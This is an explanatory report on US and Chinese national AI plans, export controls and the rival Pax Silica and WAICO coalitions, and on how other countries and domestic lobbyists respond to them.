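The translators' choice made the plan easier to quote as a bid for first place, but it matters less for the plan as a whole, because other passages are ambitious in any translation. The State Council wanted China's AI theories, technologies and applications to reach "world-leading levels" by 2030 and to occupy "the commanding heights of AI technology". An American official who read "a major centre" would have found those phrases close by.

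Careless repetition distorted China's stated goal more than the translation did. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) says that China aims to be the world's "primary" leader in the technology, which keeps the translators' adjective but changes the noun. A year later, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) says that China claims to be the "world leader in AI" in 2030, citing a news outlet. A country can have a very productive centre of research without leading every part of the technology, let alone dominating the market.

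A similar problem affects the Chinese term 通用人工智能, which English speakers often translate as "artificial general intelligence". A commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* prefers "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which Transformer also calls the more direct translation. The Chinese term doesn't necessarily mean a machine that outperforms people at every mental task. This choice of translation could matter more than the one between "primary" and "major", because an American who reads AGI into a Chinese plan may see a race towards a single decisive invention.

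### Targets written for officials at home

Paul Triolo, one of the plan's translators, and Jimmy Goodrich tried early on to correct American impressions of China's AI. In New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), they complained of "numerous unfounded reports" that China had already overtaken the United States or led the world in AI, and found it still behind in university programmes, qualified teachers, the number of AI companies and advanced chips. The Wuzhen Institute, a think tank with government connections, had said in January that China trailed on most indicators, including private investment and patents.

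The larger claim is so easy to make that it appears even in their essay, where a table summarises the 2017 plan as a road map for China "to dominate AI sector globally by 2030".

Triolo and Goodrich also doubted that a plan from the State Council would necessarily accomplish much. Earlier government drives on the "internet of things" in 2008 and big data in 2013 seemed to have faded. In AI, they thought, the government was building on momentum that private companies had created. When it named a "national team" in November 2017, it gave Baidu responsibility for autonomous vehicles and Alibaba for smart cities, work that both companies were already doing.

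Chinese officials saw the plan mainly as a signal of where to find careers and money. *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (Sheehan, 2018) argues that the important part was how provinces and cities carried it out, and that Western coverage focused too much on the central government's targets. Shanghai and Beijing were soon competing to become the country's AI centre. Early in 2018 the city of Beijing announced a large AI park in an outlying district, but Triolo and Goodrich could see no major resources behind it.

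The Green Book probably raised some of its numbers to fit the government's overall goal of 70 percent, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, and the chip targets rested on projections that were far too optimistic. Even if nobody expected to reach such targets, provincial officials could treat them as encouragement, and American trade officials saw them as forecasts of how much business foreign companies would lose.

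The American official's reading of the plan had some basis. Between 2015 and 2023, Chinese firms accounted for nearly a quarter of the worldwide growth in exports from the plan's industries, and German and American competitors lost sales whether or not the drafters had foreigners in mind. The published targets were also a poor guide to which industries would succeed. China was already on course to dominate shipbuilding before 2015, but it missed its 2020 chip target by two-thirds.

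Foreign governments therefore had good reason to watch what Beijing funded and what Chinese companies sold, and to treat the headline targets with caution. Beijing made this harder when it stopped talking about Made in China 2025. Its silence removed an irritant but left outsiders with less official information about a policy it was still pursuing.

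## Do the American and Chinese AI plans of 2025 and 2026 answer each other?

The American and Chinese governments seem to have written their AI plans of summer 2025 largely independently, and the plans came out close together mostly because the two governments were following unrelated calendars. Each government responds mainly to what the other builds, buys or forbids, and much less to the strategies it publishes. The clearest case of copying came in October 2026, when China proposed export controls with a threshold that the United States had used first.

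### The two plans of July 2025

The White House opens its plan by saying it wants to win the AI race because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards and reap broad ..." (annotated in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025). To that end, it proposes fewer rules for companies, faster permits for data centres and power stations, and getting allies to build on American technology. The full text, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), assigns most of the work to named federal agencies.

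Beijing addressed its Global AI Governance Action Plan to "all parties" and called AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, none of the thirteen points has a budget, a deadline or a responsible ministry.

| | American plan, 23 July | Chinese governance plan, 26 July |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Global dominance in AI | AI for good, with respect for national sovereignty |
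| Main audience | Federal agencies | Other governments, especially in developing countries |
| The other country | Named as a rival in energy, models and standards | No country named |
| Open models | Leading models "founded on American values" | Open-source communities across borders |
| Exports | Complete AI packages for allies; tighter controls on adversaries | Shared infrastructure, laboratories and training; fewer "technology barriers" |
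| Standards | Counter "authoritarian influence" in international bodies | Work through the same international bodies |
| Risk | Test the most advanced models for weapons and cyber risks | Shared risk assessment and tiered management |

Three days after the White House told officials to remove diversity and climate change from the government's AI risk guidelines, Beijing called for energy and water standards, less algorithmic bias and protection for women and children. Beijing was using the ordinary language of United Nations documents, though some of these contrasts look like a point-by-point rebuttal. The Chinese plan relies heavily on one such document, the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and supports the two AI bodies that the compact proposed.

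Beijing's call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" looks more like a reply, since it brings to mind American chip controls. But those controls were almost three years old by then, and Beijing had responded to them long before.

The American plan was clearly a response to China, but more to its power stations, models and companies than to any Chinese plan. The White House complained that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China "rapidly built out their grid". It ordered tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition. The plan's main text cited no Chinese strategy, not even the 2017 plan that American officials had quoted for years.

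It also told the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to compare their use of AI regularly with that of competitors and adversaries, and to adapt their programmes to the results. In Richardson's arms-race model, this would make the reaction to a rival (k) routine. It could also make the reaction more accurate, because a Pentagon that measures what the Chinese armed forces actually use is less likely to base its own build-up on a figure in a planning document. It may also find that it had underestimated them.

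### Two calendars

Trump's order of 23 January 2025 gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. The deadline was 22 July, and the White House published the plan a day later. China's release date came from the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Its governance plan was one of several initiatives launched when the conference opened on 26 July, along with a new centre for AI governance, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). Diplomatic texts like the governance plan usually take months because several ministries have to agree on the wording.

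At the following year's conference in Shanghai, on 17 July 2026, China's planning agency and other departments released another plan for international cooperation. China Daily reported that it covered eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development. The White House had published no new action plan that week. Chinese officials evidently like to announce a plan at the conference whether or not there is a new American one.

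The Loop, a political science blog, treated the three-day gap in 2025 as deliberate, but Mok's suggestion of a coincidence fits the calendars better. Beijing could still expect an offer of cooperation to look generous beside the American plan. That would have been a reason to prepare the announcement carefully, but not to change its date.

### The AI+ plan

The AI+ plan, the closer counterpart to the American one, grew out of an initiative that Beijing first announced in 2024, according to *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan* by Strider, an American intelligence company. SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, reports that the State Council approved the plan on 31 July 2025, eight days after the White House released its own. The council dated the final text 21 August and published it on 26 August.

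Eight days is very little time to redesign a policy for an entire economy, though officials could have changed some wording before or after the approval. The policy's name and format resemble the State Council's own Internet Plus opinions of 2015 more than any American document.

China's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) lists six fields for AI: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It calls for new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The White House set no comparable targets. ChinaTalk considers the Chinese targets more symbolic than rigorous, because there is no objective way to measure them, but expects local officials to design programmes around them.

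ChinaTalk observes that the Chinese text "seems to posit China against itself". The text measures progress by Beijing's goal of modernising the country by 2035, not by the distance to the United States. The phrase "national security" appears 24 times in the American plan and once in the Chinese one, in a passage about public safety at home. The State Council didn't mention defence or the armed forces.

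The two governments nevertheless wanted many of the same things. Both promised better scientific datasets, more open-source AI and more training for workers. The White House blamed "limited and slow adoption" for holding AI back and called for a "try-first" culture, and the State Council wanted officials to tolerate trial and error. Just Security, an American law and policy forum, described the two countries as converging on diffusion (getting AI into wide use) and exports.

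The plans converge, but that is weak evidence that they answer each other. By mid-2025 both countries had capable models and many hospitals, factories and offices that barely used them, so both governments had the same reason to push adoption. Objections from friendly countries also did much to turn the United States toward exports. Janet Egan of CNAS writes that Biden's last framework for controlling chip exports provoked a backlash from allies, and that Trump rescinded it and began promoting American technology abroad instead.

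China's influence is clearer where the White House feared losing customers. It warned that failing to meet foreign demand would cause countries "to turn to our rivals". Caleb Withers, also of CNAS, wrote that Chinese open models were beating American ones in both capabilities and usage, and he agreed that catching up should be a priority. No announcement by Beijing had prompted this part of the plan, and the Chinese models came from companies, so it is a counter-plan only in a loose sense.

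The two governments also offered their technology on different terms. Washington offered its complete packages to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". The State Council offered open-source technology and help with computing power, data and training, without such a condition. Beijing also had sales in mind, since its July plan encouraged "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry" among the ways to help developing countries.

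### Why did Beijing leave out its rival?

One explanation for why the AI+ plan doesn't mention a rival is that the State Council had aims other than geopolitics. It put the planning agency in charge of AI+, and ChinaTalk points out that geopolitics is mainly the job of the foreign and state security ministries. Beijing also deals with military AI in other plans. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, according to the defence publisher Janes.

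The other explanation is caution about foreign readers. After Made in China 2025, Chinese officials knew that Washington could use a new plan against them. On the day the plan came out, the planning agency said it sent positive signals at home and proposed a new model of cooperation abroad, according to the headline of GMT8 Press' *Opinions on Further Implementing the "Artificial Intelligence +" Action* (2025). So at least some officials had foreigners in mind. ChinaTalk also allows for this explanation, noting that it can judge only what the Chinese state chooses to say in public.

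The Five-Year Plan helps to weigh the two explanations because it covers both AI and China's place in the world. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, translated by EUCLERA, an EU project on Chinese law, emphasizes rivalry in its opening chapter. It describes competition between major countries as "more intricate and intense than ever" and states that China must secure the "strategic initiative in fierce international competition", but it names no other country there. Its passages on AI are mostly about computing power, data, factories, schools and clinics, though they also call for China to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications".

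China's main planning document puts the contest in its first chapter, so Chinese drafters were probably not trying to hide it. This suggests that different aims explain most of the AI+ plan's silence. The 2017 plan doesn't name the United States either, so that omission was not new.

Caution could explain why the AI+ plan leaves out the 2017 plan's talk of international competition and a first-mover advantage, but so could growing confidence. Meicen Sun, quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), recalls that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers were still worried about falling too far behind the United States. Officials who worry less about a rival have less reason to mention it. Earlier drafts of the AI+ plan would show whether anyone had removed such language, but none are public.

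### General AI in the Five-Year Plan

The chapter on computing and algorithms in China's Five-Year Plan has one clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The chapter encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". A separate box on brain science adds the goal of a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". Many American AI companies say they are trying to build AGI, so a Chinese plan written to answer them would probably discuss it at greater length.

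Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Whether it is the first depends partly on the translation, and a commenter in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* says that the same Chinese term has been in the country's AI plans since 2017. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Johanna Costigan notes that the government left general AI out of its 2026 work report, and infers that the government sees it as a longer-term goal.

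The White House hadn't mentioned AGI in its plan, so China's planners weren't matching an American target here. That doesn't settle whether China is seeking AGI.

### A reply to the chip controls

Experts disagree about the Five-Year Plan's tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called it "remarkably subdued" on AI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to the DigiChina collection, counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan, and saw "striking similarities" to the American plan. He wrote that both governments treated AI as crucial to strategic competition and wanted to speed up its development and spread. He thought they differed most over the role of the state. Washington mainly wanted to remove obstacles, while Beijing wanted to build chips, computing networks and a national data market that didn't depend on the United States.

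That last aim is where the Five-Year Plan does answer Washington. Paul Triolo points out that Chinese officials drafted the previous plan before the American chip controls of 2022 and later. He finds the new one more concerned with security and with breaking bottlenecks. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, describes what this means in practice. China can't easily buy the best chips, so it is trying to get more out of those it has:

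- a national network sends work to data centres with spare capacity
- Beijing takes more control over where local governments build new ones
- companies and agencies move to large shared cloud services, which China uses at about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States

Washington was only part of the cause. Local governments had been building data centres without enough demand or electricity, and Beijing would have wanted to stop the waste even with unlimited foreign chips. But the chip shortage made the waste more expensive, and American officials had deliberately caused much of that shortage. This link between American and Chinese policy is far more direct than any between the two governments' AI plans.

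### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a list of banned or restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

The ministries would ban some AI exports outright, including models trained on the most sensitive national data, high-performance agents for defence or critical infrastructure, and AI that writes and alters malicious software. Rong Zhihui (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article on the draft, explains when the core technology of other large models would be restricted. A model has to meet only one of three conditions:

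- its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training
- it ranks among the world's ten best

Under the third condition, a smaller Chinese model could become free to export simply because foreign models had overtaken it.

The rules have wide exemptions. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and the rules wouldn't apply to technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry also promised simpler licences for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad. The main targets are sales of ownership, licences to use the technology abroad, foreign takeovers and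 the installation of unpublished models overseas. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 both have more than two trillion parameters, according to Rong, but of the two only ERNIE is closed, so it wouldn't qualify for the open-source exemption.

The ministry opened the draft for comment until 15 November, but required exporters to register certain transfers immediately. It said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as AI-generated malware that could threaten critical infrastructure. It also called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

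### Did Beijing copy Washington?

The figure of 10^26 calculations is strong evidence of copying. Biden used it in his October 2023 order to decide which developers must report to the government. His January 2025 framework would have required licences to export the weights (the learned parameters) of closed models above the same threshold, while exempting models with published weights. Beijing's proposed control is very similar to this one, which Trump's administration rescinded before companies had to comply. China's commerce ministry came close to admitting the copying when it said, as Rong reports, that it had consulted common international practice.

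The rest of the draft resembles American policy less. Washington mainly restricts chips and chipmaking machines to deny China something it lacks, while Beijing wants to keep technology it already has. The list dates from 2001, and in July 2025 the ministries added several lithium battery technologies. The translation of the Ministry of Commerce's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) describes that addition as a sign of confidence that China led the world in these technologies. Adding AI looks like the next step in the same policy.

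The immediate cause of the new controls seems to have been a proposed takeover. Manus, a Chinese start-up known for its AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the deal the following April. Manus announced in August that it would stay independent. Rong thinks the case did much to bring about the controls, which would give Beijing clearer grounds to stop such a sale in advance.

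Chinese officials were also discussing controls well before October. According to the OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), regulators had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu by July, aiming to stop the West from acquiring Chinese technology. AsiaOne adds that Beijing had been worried by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. China was therefore reacting to two American companies, and it took its method partly from the American government.

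Each side now complains that the other exploits its innovations. In its 2025 plan, the White House wanted to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". Cui Fan, a Chinese trade law professor, told Global Times that the revised list would keep China's best technologies from being "cherry-picked". He also accused certain countries of restricting Chinese research while forcing China to hand over technology.

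China had answered an American control much more clearly a year earlier. On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later China's commerce ministry announced new controls on rare earths, batteries and other materials. Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* sets out this sequence. The Chinese controls included their own 50 percent ownership rule and, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, for the first time required licences for some sales between two foreign countries. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) notes that a ministry spokesman presented the measures as partly a response to the American rule.

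In that case the dates, the content and the official explanation are all consistent with a reply. But six announcements are a lot to write in ten days, so the ministry had probably prepared much of the package in advance and was waiting for an occasion to release it.

The draft of October 2026 had no such trigger, but Washington may still respond to it. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that the United States could soon retaliate with its own restrictions, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). American officials could easily see the draft as hostile, even if Beijing mostly wanted to prevent another sale like Manus's.

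## How do other powers respond to the American and Chinese plans?

Most other governments try to get something from both the United States and China. They copy parts of the American and Chinese plans, especially the spending on computing power, but few expect to overtake either. When Washington told its partners in 2026 that they couldn't join both sides' AI coalitions, many avoided choosing.

### The European Union's two arguments

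The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its first AI strategy in April 2018 and named both leaders as reasons to act. It noted that the American government had spent about €970 million on unclassified AI research in 2016, and that China's 2017 plan aimed at global leadership by 2030. It also compared private investment in AI in 2016:

| Region | Private investment, 2016 |
|---|---|
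| Europe | €2.4–3.2 billion |
| Asia | €6.5–9.7 billion |
| North America | €12.1–18.6 billion |

The Commission used the gap to argue that European governments and companies should together invest at least €20 billion by the end of 2020. Its strategy was therefore partly a response to other powers' plans, but a military threat had little to do with it, since the largest gap was with North America and the United States was an ally. The Commission was worried about losing business, as the founders of ESPRIT had been more than thirty years earlier.

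The EU also argued that it could lead in developing AI "for good and for all", with ethical and legal rules based on its own values, and that it didn't need to catch up with anyone. That idea led to the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and puts the strictest duties on the riskiest uses.

By 2025 the first argument was gaining ground. In February Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told a summit in Paris that "the AI race is far from being over" and announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. Three weeks earlier, American companies had presented Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, at the White House. In April the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan proposed up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission also wanted to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, noting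 that the EU trailed the United States and China.

Stargate probably influenced the size of the European announcement more than its content, because the EU had been setting up smaller public "AI factories" since 2024. The Commission kept the AI Act in its 2025 plan, mostly by promising to help companies comply with it. That November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, officially because technical standards weren't ready, but it also said the change would help European competitiveness. The EU will find it hard to keep regulation as its distinctive strength while it measures itself against less regulated rivals.

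### Putin's remark to schoolchildren

On 1 September 2017, President Vladimir Putin told pupils across Russia that whoever became the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world". He added that he wouldn't want anyone to have a monopoly, and that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge as it did with nuclear technology.

Foreigners mostly repeated the first part of Putin's remark. The technology site The Verge changed his "whoever" to "the nation that leads in AI" in its headline. Elon Musk responded on Twitter that competition between nations for superiority in AI would be the most likely cause of a third world war. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs American legislators, quoted Putin's remark in a report on AI and national security as a sign that Russia intended to pursue the technology.

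Putin was encouraging children to study science, and Russia did not have a national AI strategy until two years later. His offer to share may have been insincere, but his worry about a monopoly would have made sense if Russia expected another country to lead.

Russia's AI strategy of October 2019 raises the same worry. It says that a few leading participants in the world market are trying to dominate it and are creating barriers for everyone else, but it names no country. The strategy aims for Russia to join the leading countries and become technologically independent, a much more modest goal than world dominance.

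In November 2023 Putin said that Western AI models often ignored Russian culture, called their dominance in Russia unacceptable, and promised a new version of the country's AI strategy. He approved it in February 2024, two years after the invasion of Ukraine led to heavy sanctions. The revised text treats restrictions by "unfriendly" foreign states as an obstacle to Russian AI. Like China's latest Five-Year Plan, it responds more to Western export restrictions than to Western AI strategies.

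President Donald Trump later endorsed the idea in Putin's most famous sentence, saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Chan and Tang, 2026, *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*).

India used the AI plan of its rival China mainly for reference. In its June 2018 strategy, the government think tank NITI Aayog surveyed foreign AI policies, including China's and those of friendlier countries such as Japan and France. It proposed making India an "AI garage" that would develop products at home and then offer them to other developing countries. India has a disputed border with China, but this part of its strategy is closer to emulation than to a reaction to a threat.

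### Two coalitions

By 2026 the United States and China were competing to sign up other governments. In late 2025 the United States had launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of everything AI depends on, from minerals to finished models.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* doesn't mention China, but the coalition members who sign it agree to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to protect investment from "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices", both familiar American complaints about Chinese industry. The Hungarian Institute of International Affairs' *Pax Silica* calls the initiative a response to China's growing dominance and notes that China mined 69.2 percent of the world's rare earths in 2024. On this reading, the initiative responds more to China's control of materials than to any Chinese AI plan.

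China's coalition is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, months before Pax Silica existed, so it can't have begun as a reply to the American coalition. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Laos among them, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela.

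| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Non-binding declaration | Intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai |
| Main business | Supply chains for minerals, energy, chips and models | Development aid, governance and technical standards |
| Size in summer 2026 | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan | 38 signatories by mid-August |
| Main attraction | Joint investment and access to advanced American technology | Training, shared applications and a say in the rules |

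The two coalitions overlap less in what they offer than their rivalry suggests. A country could buy American chips through one and discuss standards in the other without breaking either side's published terms. China also made offers that had little to do with the most advanced AI. The day after the signing, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years, and promised to help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system.

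Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the group unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still thinks it is the best-placed group of its kind.

The EU joined Pax Silica, the US-led chip alliance, on 25 June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty" and notes that the Commission had just adopted measures to strengthen Europe's own chip supply. Several member states were already moving to join on their own, which put pressure on Brussels to sign for all of them. But Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reports that France and several other countries first wanted to know how the coalition would be run and how it related to the G7. The EU had also agreed to buy at least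 $40 billion of American AI chips under a trade deal, so in practice its sovereignty policy meant relying on American suppliers while paying for European alternatives.

### Washington asks its partners to choose

At a Pax Silica summit in June 2026, 35 governments signed a second American text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, often called the AI Opportunity Statement. The signatories included coalition members and other governments that wanted to work with Washington on AI. They supported "pro-innovation" regulation, cross-border investment and both open and closed models, and said they would explore exporting AI technology together. Neither this statement nor the Pax Silica Declaration has a clause against joining other organisations.

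In August the State Department was preparing to add that condition. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026) describes its draft letter to the 35 signatories, which Reuters obtained. The drafters wrote that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" and that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". They didn't name China, but an American official told Reuters that the purpose was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

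The letter is a much clearer response to WAICO than Pax Silica is. Reuters saw the draft within a month of the signing in Shanghai, and Kazakhstan's decision to join both groups had alarmed officials in Washington. Martina couldn't determine when the State Department would send the letter, or whether officials would change it first.

By October the department was taking a similar position in public. It told Chan and Tang that countries couldn't be trusted partners in Pax Silica "while substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. That wording is softer than the draft's, since a country could belong to WAICO without doing much in it. The department may have chosen it to keep Kazakhstan's minerals in the American coalition.

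### China's answer

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied five days after the Reuters report. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, said that China "firmly opposes forcing countries to take sides" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on August 19, 2026*, 2026). He said every country had the right to choose its own AI partners, and asked all sides to respect each other's "digital sovereignty".

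This exchange was quicker and more direct than any between the two governments' national strategies. The spokesman answered a journalist's question about the letter but did not retaliate. He could have replied in kind by telling WAICO's members to leave Pax Silica, but China did better by letting them stay in both. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, told Chan and Tang that Beijing has to court other countries to build a coalition, whereas the United States already has powerful allies.

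ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) traces the phrase "digital sovereignty" to a position paper that China had already taken to the United Nations in July. The paper upheld each country's right to choose its own path in digital technology. That principle protects governments that want to buy from both sides, but it also protects China's censorship and data rules from foreign criticism.

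China is less open with its technology than its diplomats suggest. In October the Chinese embassy in Washington said that "AI should not be owned by major countries", ten days after Beijing published draft controls on AI exports. The draft exempts open-source models, so developing countries would keep access to most of the AI they use, but Beijing would decide who could buy the rest.

### How Southeast Asia responded

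Southeast Asian governments have not responded as a bloc. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament in September that ASEAN, the regional association, had no position on either coalition, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026).

At least four ASEAN members have joined the Chinese organisation. Indonesia and Laos were founding members, and Fudan University (2026) reports that Vietnam and Brunei signed on 31 July. China has invited Singapore to join, and Teo said the government would consider it. In late November, The Star's *Pax Silica* (2026) described Malaysia as still determined not to take sides.

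Indonesia is the most open about wanting to take part in both plans. Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of its National Economic Council, said, "We should be able to be part of both", and added that Indonesia should choose the best system. The country has nickel and copper, which both sides want. But analysts warn that joining the Chinese organisation could limit Indonesia's access to American models (Yuniar, 2026, *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act*).

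It is hard to tell whether Washington's demand has changed anyone's mind. WAICO grew from 29 signatories to 38 in about a month, but the draft letter became public only at the end of that month, two weeks after Vietnam and Brunei had signed. Singapore's decision will be a better test because the country has American investment to lose. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, is opening an office there.

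### What smaller powers can bargain with

Kazakhstan has gone furthest in dealing with both sides. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, joined Pax Silica in Washington in June 2026 and was in Shanghai three weeks later for the WAICO ceremony. The country has critical minerals and cheap electricity for data centres. Earlier that year, its government signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving the American chipmaker Nvidia, to build a "data center valley". Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

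These sums don't prove that joining both coalitions brings in money. The Chinese figure covers investment in every industry, and all of it came before Kazakhstan joined either one. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, called the country's position "very precarious", though she also said "everyone is hedging".

Some governments hedge through the technology they buy rather than the agreements they sign. Humain, a Saudi AI company, unveiled a platform in September built on an open Chinese model, while Saudi Arabia also has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, expects Japan to stay close to the United States on chips and security but to accept cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". The United States would find this harder to forbid than hedging through agreements, because companies can download an open model without going through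 a foreign ministry.

Partners also remind Washington that it needs them. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios in *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that the United States had to get its technology deployed around the world to keep its global position. He said his own country sought "strategic autonomy" by working with trusted partners.

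This kind of bargaining depends on the rivalry. If Washington and Beijing stopped competing for partners, they would have less reason to outbid each other for minerals from Kazakhstan and Indonesia. The EU would lose less, because it wants its own computing power whether or not the United States and China are on good terms. It also has a strong bargaining position, since the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for machines that make advanced chips.

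Britain and Germany have fewer options than their wealth suggests. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, told Chan and Tang that such countries have no powerful frontier models of their own, and that their access to advanced AI "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". They hedge mostly by keeping on good terms with the United States while they try to build a fallback. France has gone further with its start-up Mistral, whose October 2026 model outperformed some advanced Chinese models.

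## How does a foreign plan become an argument in domestic debate?

A foreign plan usually enters a domestic debate when someone who wants something from the government quotes a single line from it. China's 2030 goal for AI is the best-documented case. The State Council announced it in July 2017, and OpenAI was still citing it to the White House nearly eight years later.

### From Beijing to Washington and back

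The examples below follow that goal and the wider worry about Chinese AI that grew around it. Most of the American examples come from Transformer, an online AI policy publication, and *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Publication | July 2017: the State Council aims to make China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030 |
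| Translation | Within two weeks: American specialists publish the plan in English |
| Summary | November 2017: Eric Schmidt says in Washington that China will "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030 |
| Law | August 2018: Congress creates the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt later chairs |
| Budget | March 2023: the Pentagon asks for $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, up from about $800 million in 2021 |
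| Hearing | July 2023: Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, tells a House subcommittee that China spends three times as much on AI as the United States |
| Lobbying | March 2025: OpenAI warns the White House of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" |
| The rival's reading | July 2025: a participant at a meeting in Shanghai says the new American plan makes it harder to argue for safety rules in China |

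These events didn't necessarily cause one another. Wang's testimony, for instance, can't have prompted the Pentagon's request, which came four months earlier. The armed forces also had their own reasons to want AI.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024 and found that industry witnesses first connected light regulation with American values and with staying ahead of China. Several senators then made the same connection. They may have needed little persuading after years of warnings about China. Witnesses can also correct claims about China. In April 2026, Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were pursuing several different AI races and were less focused on AGI than American companies were.

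Chinese readers follow American lobbying as well as American plans. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported on OpenAI's letter three days after the company sent it. Xiao, at Tsinghua University, writes in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates many American policy discussions. Americans read Chinese speeches just as quickly. Xi Jinping told the Politburo on 25 April 2025 that China must master high-end chips, and the research centre CSET published an English translation three days later.

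### What companies wanted from the argument

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the argument early. In April 2018 senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He told them that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling "behind Chinese competitors". His notes, which a press photographer captured, included the answer "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case anyone proposed breaking up Facebook. His warning was about Chinese companies, so it referred at most indirectly to the State Council's plan.

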